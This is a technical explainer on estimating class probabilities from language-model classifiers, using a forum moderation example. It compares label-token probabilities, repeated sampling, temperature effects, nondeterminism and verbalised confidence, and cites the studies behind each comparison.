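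The fix was to start the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This put more than half of the probability on the permitted numbers for the median item in all nine models tested, and raised the Qwen3 average AUROC to 0.62. The Brier score was still 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. Prompts that ask one model to grade another's answer often quote a question in the same way, so this case is more common than it may seem.

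A low total probability on the label tokens is a warning sign, but the estimate may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that uses the probability of "True" as a model's confidence in its own answer. On trivia questions, the Qwen3 models assigned almost no probability to "True" and "False" combined, and the probability of "True" alone had an AUROC of 0.47. Dividing it by the sum of the two probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.86. Users should therefore record the total before dividing by it, read some full replies when it is below about one half, and then test the estimate against known answers.

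### Why the probabilities crowd towards 0 and 1

Even a correctly read token probability may be extreme. In the earlier calculation, reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.3 moved a probability of 0.80 to 0.97. The same weight moves a probability of 0.60 to 0.92. With a weight of 0.1, the log-odds rise by 6 instead of 2, and 0.80 becomes 0.9994. Fine-tuning on one recorded label per item can also make probabilities extreme once a model fits its training items closely, because log loss is lowest when the recorded label has a probability of 1.

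*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The base model spread its probability over several first tokens, while the tuned model assigned 0.995 to its most likely one. Forcing the tuned model to start with one of its other top-20 tokens barely changed how often it solved the problem. These tokens begin a worked solution rather than name a class, but the result shows that a token's very low probability doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

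The most direct recent measurements for labels are in Sengupta's *Depth or Description?* (November 2026). Sengupta read token probabilities from Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Gemma models, using 10,946 prompts for each model. For Gemma, 94.7% of the values were below 0.01 or above 0.99. In one test, the models answered questions about 15 attributes of 101 named animals, such as whether the animal lays eggs, and Sengupta compared the answers with a published table.

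| Model | Log loss as read | Log loss after fitting a temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.247 | fit rejected |
| Nemotron | 0.577 | 0.429 |
| GLM | 0.621 | 0.529 |
| Gemma | 0.693 | 0.261 |

Gemma's raw probabilities did worse than predicting each attribute's base rate for every animal, which gives a log loss of 0.573. The best temperature for Gemma was about 6.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.67. The average of the four models had a log loss of 0.299 without any fitting, but its probabilities were too low throughout. Attributes to which it gave about 0.45 were present 78% of the time. Temperature scaling can't correct a consistent bias in one direction, because it only moves probabilities towards or away from one half.

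Sengupta also compared the averaged probabilities with the share of cases in each class that have a given feature, using three datasets. The mean error was 0.105 for the animals, better than the 0.127 from counting the training data. For breast cancer it was 0.099, against 0.043 from counting all the training cases and 0.175 from counting one case per class. For iris flowers, the model average did about as well as counting a single flower per class. Sengupta concludes that a token reading is worth a few labelled examples. The models may have seen these well-known datasets in their own training, so they could do worse on unfamiliar material.

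Even at temperature zero, 43% of Gemma's repeated readings changed, one of them by 0.75. For both Qwen and GLM, counts from six earlier answers predicted the model's own later answers better than token readings did. This may be partly because the readings and the answers came from different prompts.

### The case for reading probabilities directly

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes the best-known argument for using a model's probabilities directly. Asking a model a question about language tests both whether it has the relevant information and whether it can report it, while a direct measurement requires only that it have the information. For example, to test whether a model has learned that "The archer released the arrow" is more plausible than "The archer released the interview", a researcher can compare the probabilities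 it assigns to the last words or ask it which word is more likely.

"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares reading probabilities directly from a model with asking the model questions in a prompt. It reports four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, using three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models. Direct measurement nearly always did best, and the prompted answers agreed with it less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. A model that answers a prompt wrongly may therefore still have the relevant information.

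The argument applies only partly to labelling. Hu and Levy also used token probabilities to score answers such as "Yes" and "No" to their questions, and this method did worse in their comparison. A forum that asks a model "Is this comment abusive?" and reads the label's token probability is using the same method. Their results do not show that this estimate is better than a percentage written by the model. They also tested no chat models, and they don't claim that prompting is always worse.

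The case for reading label-token probabilities is stronger for the decision distribution. When a model answers immediately, the software draws the label from these same probabilities, so the model does not have to report anything about itself. One call can also replace many samples, since estimating a probability of 0.98 to within one percentage point by sampling would take about 750 runs.

Written reasoning breaks this link, because the label's probability is then conditional on the one reasoning text that precedes it. If r stands for a reasoning text, the decision distribution is

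P(label) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(label | r)

and the token reading supplies only P(label | r) for a single r. Suppose 70% of the model's reasoning texts about a comment conclude that it is abusive, the others conclude the opposite, and the label follows the conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The model returns "abusive" in about 70% of runs, but every reading is either 0.99 or 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues measured how early a small Qwen model's verdict becomes predictable. The model wrote several lines of working on simple arithmetic questions before giving a yes or no verdict, and they calculated the probability of both verdicts at each token. On average, the eventual verdict reached a stable probability of at least 0.88 between 17 and 31 tokens before it appeared. This was also true of many wrong verdicts. Label probabilities mostly reflect what the model has already written, so estimating the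 decision distribution requires averaging them over many reasoning texts.

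## Estimating class probabilities by repeated sampling

The sampled estimate of a label's probability is the number of runs that return that label divided by the number of runs, n. If a model labels a comment "abusive" in 83 of 100 runs, the estimate is 0.83.

Each run is one draw from the decision distribution for this prompt and these settings, so the counts estimate that distribution directly. The counts reflect everything that affects the final label, including alternative spellings, multi-token labels, written reasoning and the program that extracts the label from the reply. The user doesn't have to find the right token position or add up the probabilities of label variants. Refusals and unreadable replies need a separate class, since dropping them changes the shares of the other classes.

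The runs have to be separate calls. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random whole numbers from 0 to 9, and some versions of the prompt included its earlier picks. When the prompt listed all of them, the model tended to avoid its recent numbers. When it listed only the last one, successive answers were strongly correlated. Asking for 20 labels of the same comment in one reply would be cheaper, but it risks the same dependence between answers.

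The prompt must also stay the same. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), GPT-4 and PaLM 2 produced highly consistent labels across identical runs, but changing the prompt reduced agreement for every model tested. If one wording gives "abusive" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.45, the pooled figure of 0.70 doesn't describe the model's behavior under either prompt. Variation between prompts is informative in other ways, but it is a different measurement from variation between runs of the same prompt. Agreement across runs or prompts also doesn't establish that a label is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which reorders options and renames labels, has a separate category for answers that are consistent but incorrect.

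### Sampling error

If the true probability of a label is p, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model outputs a class with probability 0.8, an estimate of that probability from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.04, so about 95% of such estimates fall between 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

| Runs | Standard error when p = 0.8 | Upper 95% limit for a label that never appeared |
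|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The last column matters for rare classes. A label with a probability of 3% never appears in 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so its absence doesn't show that the model would never return it. An estimate of exactly zero also makes log loss infinite if that label is correct. Adding one to every count avoids zero estimates. With two classes and 100 runs, an unseen label then gets a probability of 1/102.

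With four runs, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. When the true probability is 0.8, the estimate is 1 in 41% of cases, 0.75 in another 41%, and 0.5 or lower in the rest. The forum that deletes comments above 0.95 would therefore delete many comments that should go to a moderator. Even if every run returns "abusive", the forum needs 59 runs to be 95% confident that the probability is above 0.95.

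An average over a dataset needs far fewer samples per item. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that its summary measures for Llama 3 8B on a set of school mathematics problems settled after about three samples per question, as the formula predicts. With 1,000 items, three samples each and p = 0.8 throughout, the standard error is 0.007 for the average but 0.23 for any one item.

Ranking probabilities also takes fewer samples than measuring them accurately. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated next-token probabilities of the open model OLMo-7B by sampling, and reports correlations of 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. A single sample can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, so estimates can correlate fairly well with the true probabilities even when each one is very crude. Precise work needs far more samples. Radvand, Duenyas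 and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, tested whether a particular model had written a text, and needed about 1,000 samples to nearly match the results from exact probabilities in most settings.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

Temperature changes the quantity that the counts estimate. For two one-token labels and a model that answers immediately, dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a label has probability 0.8 at temperature 1, its odds are 4 to 1. They become 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5 (probability 0.94) and 2 to 1 at temperature 2 (probability 0.67). Each is the correct decision distribution for its temperature, so a sampled estimate is hard to interpret unless the temperature is stated.

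Low temperatures are common in practice. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) classified 428 software issue reports with six models, running each configuration three times at temperature 0.2 and taking a majority vote. This is a reasonable way to get stable labels, but the vote shares would be poor estimates of the probabilities at temperature 1. If one of two labels has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, its odds rise from 4 to 1 to 1,024 to 1 at temperature 0.2, so three runs would almost always agree.

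In this simple case, the user can undo the effect of temperature by raising the observed odds to the power T. At low temperatures, however, the minority label may never appear in the samples, and the odds then can't be converted. The conversion fails for models that reason before answering, because temperature also changes the reasoning they write.

Repeated sampling at temperature 0 doesn't reveal the distribution, because a label with a temperature-1 probability of 0.51 comes back every time, just as one with a probability of 0.99 does, apart from the hardware effects described below. Using the distribution can improve accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared a model's greedy ratings of text with the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

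Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues followed the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, which are temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does, and a comment has two possible labels, a label with a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1 appears in 91% of runs. A label with a probability of 0.86 rises above 0.95 after the temperature is applied, so top-p removes the other label and the first appears in every run.

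Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and reasoning is always on in these models. Label counts from repeated sampling therefore describe the models only with reasoning on and under Anthropic's sampling settings.

### Models that reason before they answer

When a model reasons before answering, its decision distribution is the sum over reasoning texts described earlier, Σᵣ P(r) · P(label | r). Sampling whole replies estimates this sum, whereas reading the label token probabilities after one reasoning text gives only P(label | r) for that text. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on sampled outputs because their models often settled on an answer during the reasoning. *System1-Arena* (2026), a comparison of models on classification questions, still uses a single reading for GPT-OSS, taken from the label tokens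 after its reasoning message.

Turning off a model's reasoning does not give the probability of an answer summed over the reasoning texts the model could write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses separate notation for this sum and for the probability of answering without reasoning. The two need not match, and a model may well do better or worse at a task without its reasoning.

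If the interface returns token probabilities, the user can sample several reasoning texts and average P(label | r) over them instead of counting labels. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) bases its method on such an average. Both procedures estimate the same sum, but averaging is never less precise for the same number of texts, because it removes the randomness of the final draw. The gain is smaller when the finished reasoning leaves little doubt about the label. Suppose 70% of the texts lead to "abusive" with probability 0.99 and the other 30% with probability 0.02, which gives a sum of 0.699. Averaging then needs only 6% fewer texts for the same precision, because nearly all the variation is between texts. If the two probabilities were 0.80 and 0.30, it would need 77% fewer.

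Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimated answer probabilities from unfinished reasoning. They stopped reasoning texts from sixteen open-weight models at several points, sampled independent continuations from each point and counted the final answers. The count taken before any reasoning is the ordinary sampled estimate. Later counts depend on the reasoning already written, and the most common answer can change from one point to the next.

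The grading study found that, when it averaged the ratings, prompts without written reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. A plausible explanation is that probabilities read after a single reasoning text miss the variation between texts, which averaging over several texts would have captured.

### Variation at temperature 0

Hosted models can return different labels for identical requests, even under settings that should prevent this. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about following directions, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 15% on some tasks. Longer replies were less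 stable. Llama 3 8B was fully repeatable when they ran it on their own hardware without optimisations for speed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. The company requested 1,000 answers to the same prompt from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 were the same. That software was slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with an improved deterministic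 version.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they can reverse a greedy choice only if the two leading tokens are almost tied. Counting labels at temperature 0 therefore shows how often rounding reverses a near-tie on that server. The 992 to 8 split does not estimate the model's probabilities at temperature 1 and is of little use as a measure of confidence.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 identical runs of open-weight models. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, but those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Rounding disturbed the logits by similar amounts in both cases, but the softmax function converts the same logit change into a smaller probability change near 0 or 1. For two labels, a small change δ in the gap between the logits changes the probability by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.50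 moves by about 0.025 and one of 0.99 by only about 0.001.

This noise is usually minor when sampling at ordinary temperatures. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports average standard deviations for the top token's probability of roughly 0.002 to 0.006 in BF16 and below 0.001 in FP16, both common 16-bit number formats. By comparison, the sampling error from 100 runs at p = 0.8 is 0.04. Small shifts can accumulate over a long reasoning text, but the class counts from repeated runs already include that effect.

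Changes to the model are harder to average away. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name. Runs collected over several months could therefore mix samples from two decision distributions, so it is safer to collect the runs close together in time and record the date.

### How many runs classification needs, and what they cost

The right number of runs depends on whether the user wants a better label or a probability. Repeated runs often do little to improve labels. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) tested 32 combinations of model and prompt with ten runs on 100 items for each of two tasks. A majority vote beat a single run in only six combinations on one task and eight on the other, and the mean gain in accuracy was below 0.003. The main study used single runs. A majority vote returns the most frequent label more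 often than a single run does (with three votes, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.896), so it helps only where that label is right.

High overall agreement can also hide uncertain items. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran the same GPT-5.4 procedure twice to select research records for a review. The two runs kept 493 and 509 of 1,131 records but disagreed on 94 (8.3%). If the runs were independent, this rate would fit either a model that always made the same decision on about five-sixths of the records and chose either option with probability 0.5 on the rest, or a model with a probability of 0.957 for its preferred decision on every record. Two runs per record can't distinguish these cases, which need very different amounts of human checking.

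Repeated sampling multiplies the number of calls. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) note in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls at one text and one variable per call. Running each call a hundred times would take 40 million. Putting 25 texts and all four variables into each prompt reduces the original 400,000 calls to 4,000 and cuts token costs by over 80%. Six of the eight models they tested stayed within two percentage points of their single-item accuracy in batches of up to 100. But even if accuracy holds, how often a comment gets each label across runs may depend on the other comments in its batch. Anyone who combines batching with repeated sampling should check this on a few items first.

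For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million input tokens read from a cache. Suppose the forum's guideline and comment take 5,000 tokens, and the reasoning and label take 300. One run then costs 5.2 cents, and a hundred runs cost $5.20, or about $1.34 if every run after the first reads the prompt from the cache (ignoring any charge for storing it). Output accounts for $1.20 of either total, because caching only reduces the cost of input.

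The forum could save money by running every comment five times and adding 95 runs only where the labels differ. However, a comment with a 0.8 probability of being labeled "abusive" would get that label all five times in about a third of cases, and so would not get the extra runs.

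## Verbalised probabilities, which the model writes out when asked

The wording of the request determines what a verbalised estimate refers to. "The probability that this comment is abusive under the guideline" is a correctness probability, and "the percentage of moderators who would call this comment abusive" is an annotator share. A request for "your confidence" doesn't specify either.

### Request formats

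Suppose the forum now uses four labels: abusive, spam, off-topic and acceptable. It could ask for a probability in any of these formats:

| Format | Example of a reply | What the reply leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| One label with a confidence | abusive, 0.70 | How the other 0.30 divides among three labels |
| The top two labels | abusive 0.70, off-topic 0.20 | How the last 0.10 divides between two labels |
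| A full distribution | abusive 0.70, off-topic 0.20, acceptable 0.08, spam 0.02 | Whether the small numbers are real estimates or filler |
| Words | abusive, likely | The number that "likely" stands for, and the division among the other labels |

With only two labels, a single confidence fixes the whole distribution. With more, the user has to guess the rest or ask for it.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested several formats, including top-k, which asks for k guesses with a probability for each. In a two-stage version, the model lists its answers and rates them in a second turn. More guesses do not always improve calibration. According to the summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on two question sets but raised it on a third.

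A model may also rate each guess separately, so the numbers don't form a distribution. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives an example of two guesses whose probabilities add up to 110%. The paper's own prompt asks for every possible answer, with probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, the prompt adds "None of the above" to cover answers the model doesn't list.

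On multiple-choice questions, mostly medical and academic, GPT-4.1's Brier score was 0.263 with a single confidence, 0.197 with two guesses and 0.163 with a full distribution. Its AUROC rose across the same formats from 0.648 to 0.734 to 0.760, while accuracy stayed between 71% and 72%. The other three models in the main comparison also had their best Brier scores with the full distribution.

Much of the improvement in calibration comes from making the probabilities sum to 1. When the researchers dropped the instruction to do this, GPT-4.1's Brier score worsened to 0.236. Dividing the written numbers by their total brought it down to 0.159, slightly better than when the model did the adjustment itself. A user who has a number for every label can therefore normalise them in software. On open-ended questions, the model's own adjustment worked slightly better.

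The full distribution reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 73% to 67%. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that step-by-step solutions leave little room for alternative answers. Classification avoids this problem because the prompt lists the alternatives.

### Origin in a fine-tuned GPT-3

Early language models needed training or examples to state their confidence usefully. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. They wanted the model's confidence in the claim itself, which a token probability doesn't give when the claim can be worded in many ways.

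"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" created its training data by measuring how often GPT-3 answered each type of question correctly, using 100 examples per type. That percentage became the target confidence for every question of the type, so an easy question could get a low target because others of its type were hard.

The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction. The researchers tested the model on two other sets of questions, one with several acceptable answers per question (such as "Name any prime number below 208") and one on multiplication and division. They compared the model's written confidence with the token probability of its answer and with a constant forecast chosen on the training set.

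| Brier score (lower is better) | Several acceptable answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant forecast | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The written confidence was clearly best on the first set, but on the second it was no better than assigning the same confidence to every answer. Even on the first set, the written confidence was too low, because GPT-3 answered those questions correctly far more often than it had answered the training questions.

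Lin and colleagues also trained a version that used five words in place of numbers. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest", so the model must have learned what the labels meant from the training data. Current users rarely train a model this way and instead rely on how the model already uses "80%" or "likely".

### Full distributions and the repeated-softmax error

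Written probabilities are often too high, and temperature scaling is an obvious correction. But the method needs logits, and the reply contains only probabilities. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, identify the error that results from putting the probabilities into the softmax formula as if they were logits. With 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the formula gives

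exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0.1)) = 0.69

so the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, although a temperature of 1 should leave them unchanged. The distortion grows with the number of classes. If the model writes 1.0 for one class and 0 for the others, the formula returns e / (K − 1 + e) for the first class, where K is the number of classes. That is 0.73 for two classes and only 0.04 for 60.

Fitting a temperature can hide the mistake. On IMDB film reviews, the written probabilities were overconfident, which a temperature above 1 would normally correct. After the repeated softmax, the best temperature was 0.31, because it had to undo the flattening. At that temperature, a written 1.0 falls to 0.96 but a written 0.90 rises to 0.93, so some overconfident predictions become more overconfident.

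The remedy is to take logarithms first. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the missing logits up to a constant, and the constant cancels in the softmax. Temperature scaling then gives

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

At temperature 1, this leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 unchanged, and at temperature 2 it changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. It also makes the probabilities sum to 1 if those the model wrote did not.

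A written zero has no logarithm, so the analyst still has to replace it with a small number. With many classes, the choice of that number matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave 0.99 to one of 60 classes, 0.01 to another and 0 to the rest. At temperature 1.5, the 0.99 becomes 0.95 if each zero is replaced by 0.000001, but 0.61 if each is replaced by 0.001.

The 2024 experiments used Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B on three datasets: IMDB, short texts with six possible emotions, and voice-assistant commands with 60 possible purposes. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence and then the full distribution, but told the model to print only the distribution. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet at sampling temperature 0:

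| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, as written → rescaled | Log loss, as written → rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 94.2% | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.200 → 0.185 |
| Emotions (6 classes) | 54.0% | 0.078 → 0.039 | 2.106 → 2.301 |
| Voice commands (60 classes) | 79.2% | 0.111 → 0.078 | 2.762 → 1.806 |

Rescaling reduced the ECE for every model on every dataset. On the emotion texts, however, it made the log loss of Claude's written distributions worse while halving their ECE. Their log loss was already higher than 1.79, the value from giving all six emotions the same probability.

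The models also differed in how often their probabilities added up to 1. The two Claude models' probabilities did so for over 95% of the film reviews and emotion texts, while Mixtral's did so for 75% of the film reviews and 58% of the voice commands. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the total is still easy to check.

### Round numbers and missing thresholds

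Current models still use only a small share of the numbers available to them when stating their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer exam, mathematics and trick questions and give a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of the questions, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini wrote 100 for 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

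This tendency probably comes from the training text, where people usually give estimates in round numbers and "0.85" is therefore more common than "0.83". Two of Dai and Wang's findings support this explanation. In two open-weight models, multiples of five held over 92% of the probability shared by the five most likely tokens at the position where the confidence value begins. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a number from 0 to 73, 77% of its replies were still multiples of five. These findings are good evidence that models produce certain numerals disproportionately often, but they do not prove that the tendency comes from human text.

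Round numbers limit the decisions a user can make. Suppose the forum's model writes 0.95 for 42% of comments. A rule that deletes comments above some threshold must delete all of these or none of them, so the user cannot delete only the worst half.

In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (October 2025) measured how few different probabilities models write. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Amazon's Nova Pro and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 11 two-class datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to heart disease. Across all the datasets, Claude wrote 16 different probabilities, Nova Pro wrote 23 and Qwen wrote 21. Qwen's token probabilities for the same task took 41,671 different values.

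They measure control by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells and finding the smallest cell width at which every cell contains an achievable result. For recall (the share of positive items that the classifier catches), this width was 0.45 for Claude's written probabilities and 0.03 for Qwen's token probabilities. A forum that used Claude's written probabilities and wanted to catch 80% of abusive comments might therefore have no threshold that came close to that rate.

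### Remedies for round numbers

Better instructions helped only a little. In tests by Beyazit and colleagues on the combined datasets, Claude gave 15 different values with the basic prompt and the same number with a scale from 0 to 100. Telling it to avoid multiples of 0.05 raised this to 34, and asking for two decimal places raised it to 41. A more elaborate prompt had Qwen score several features of the item and combine them with weights. This increased the number of values from 28 to 179, but Qwen ranked the items less well, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

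The researchers then adjusted the scores the model had written. Their simplest method adds a random amount to each score, always too small to reach the next value the model uses. If the model uses 0.90 and 0.95 but nothing between them, comments with a score of 0.90 spread out evenly between the two. Another method trains a small neural network on labelled items to combine the written probabilities with random noise. The table compares these methods on the combined datasets. The last column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well the scores rank positive items above negative ones.

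| Method | Calls per item | Different scores | Recall spacing (lower is better) | Precision–recall area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written probability | 1 | 15 | 0.451 | 0.73 |
| Average of 20 written probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Random noise, no labelled data | 1 | 18,673 | 0.037 | 0.72 |
| Trained network with noise | 1 | 20,596 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Trained network with noise, two written probabilities | 2 | 20,607 | 0.001 | 0.79 |

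Adding noise to the scores lets the forum control how many comments it deletes, but provides no new information about which ones should be deleted. With a threshold of 0.93, the forum would delete a random 40% of the comments that scored 0.90. That may be acceptable for choosing which comments a moderator checks, but it is hard to justify to a user whose comment was deleted at random.

Averaging 20 replies improves the ranking as well as the spacing, because a written probability can vary between runs and the average reflects that variation. The trained network, which needs labelled data, achieved a similar result with two calls. Its margin of error was 0.05, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.78 is not meaningful. No method was consistently best across the 11 datasets. If the interface returns token probabilities, the user can also average the numbers the model could have written, weighting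 each by its probability.

A different scale may help with accuracy but not with the shortage of thresholds. In Dai and Wang's experiments, ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100 for all seven models. The 0 to 20 scale also reduced GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05, but it allows at most 21 values.

Asking for more decimal places involves a similar trade-off. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for two decimal places instead of one on the film reviews. Users could then set thresholds more finely, but the ECE after rescaling rose from 0.010 to 0.018.

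### Probability words

Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but an analyst has to convert them to numbers before applying a threshold, and researchers do this in different ways. Tian and colleagues used either the average answers from a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy when it used each word. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces the words evenly between 0 and 1. With five words, the top one gets 1.0 if the spacing includes both ends, but 0.9 with the interval midpoints that Lin and colleagues used. The forum's deletion threshold of 0.95 lies between these values, so whether a comment stays up could depend on the conversion alone.

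In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested what numbers models attach to words for probability. They asked 19 models for the probability described by each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated each question ten times. They compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", a word people have long disagreed about, which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. A moderator who reads "unlikely to be abusive" would therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model attaches to the phrase. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words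 such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this was weak. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but the numbers were still higher than people's.

The researchers also ran a round-trip test. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. They measured error as the average distance between the two numbers over 150 trials per model.

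Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of phrases. If k phrases each cover an equal part of the 0–100 scale and the model returns the midpoint of the correct part, the average error is 25/k. When k = 1, the model always answers 50 and the average error is 25.

| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Unavoidable error (25/k) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
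| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models generally did better. Four small models, including the last two in the table, did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. An error of about 5 points is small enough for a rough scale, but too large for a rule that treats 0.93 and 0.97 differently.

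A small round-trip error shows only that a model is consistent with itself, since a model that swapped "likely" and "unlikely" in both directions would also have a small error. The test also used the words alone, and Petridis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models assign a higher number to the same word when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. The number a model assigns to "likely abusive" may therefore vary with the comment.

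A prompt can reduce the ambiguity by defining the words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a probability range 0.1 wide. However, ten ranges provide even fewer thresholds than the round numbers did.

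## Whether verbalised probabilities describe the model's own decisions

A forum that wants the decision distribution could ask the model for it instead of sampling: "If you labelled this comment 100 times with our usual prompt, how many times would you answer 'abusive'?" For the comment that the model labelled "abusive" in 97 of 100 runs, the accurate reply is "97". When the forum asked for the probability that the comment is abusive under the guideline, the same model answered 80%. That answer was about the comment, so its difference from 97% does not show that the model mispredicted its own labels.

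A written probability can faithfully report the model's own decisions only if three conditions hold:

- The model has a stable decision distribution for the prompt and settings in question.
- The model has access to that distribution. The computation that produces the number must contain information about how this particular model would label the comment, beyond what a good reader could infer from the comment.
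- That information affects the number.

A model can write "97" as its probability of labelling a comment abusive without access to its own distribution, because the comment may be so plainly abusive that anyone would expect a language model to label it that way.

### Telling access from a good guess

Suppose the forum measures how often its model labels each of four comments "abusive", then asks that model and a different one to predict those frequencies. The figures are invented.

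| Comment | Actual frequency | The model's prediction | Another model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| A rude joke between friends | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Sarcastic praise | 15% | 55% | 50% |
| A recipe | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The forum's model predicted its own frequencies with a correlation of 0.82, and the other model predicted them with a correlation of 0.85. Both models were right about the obvious comments and wrong about the two where the forum's model behaves unusually, so the 0.82 is no evidence that the forum's model has access to its own decisions.

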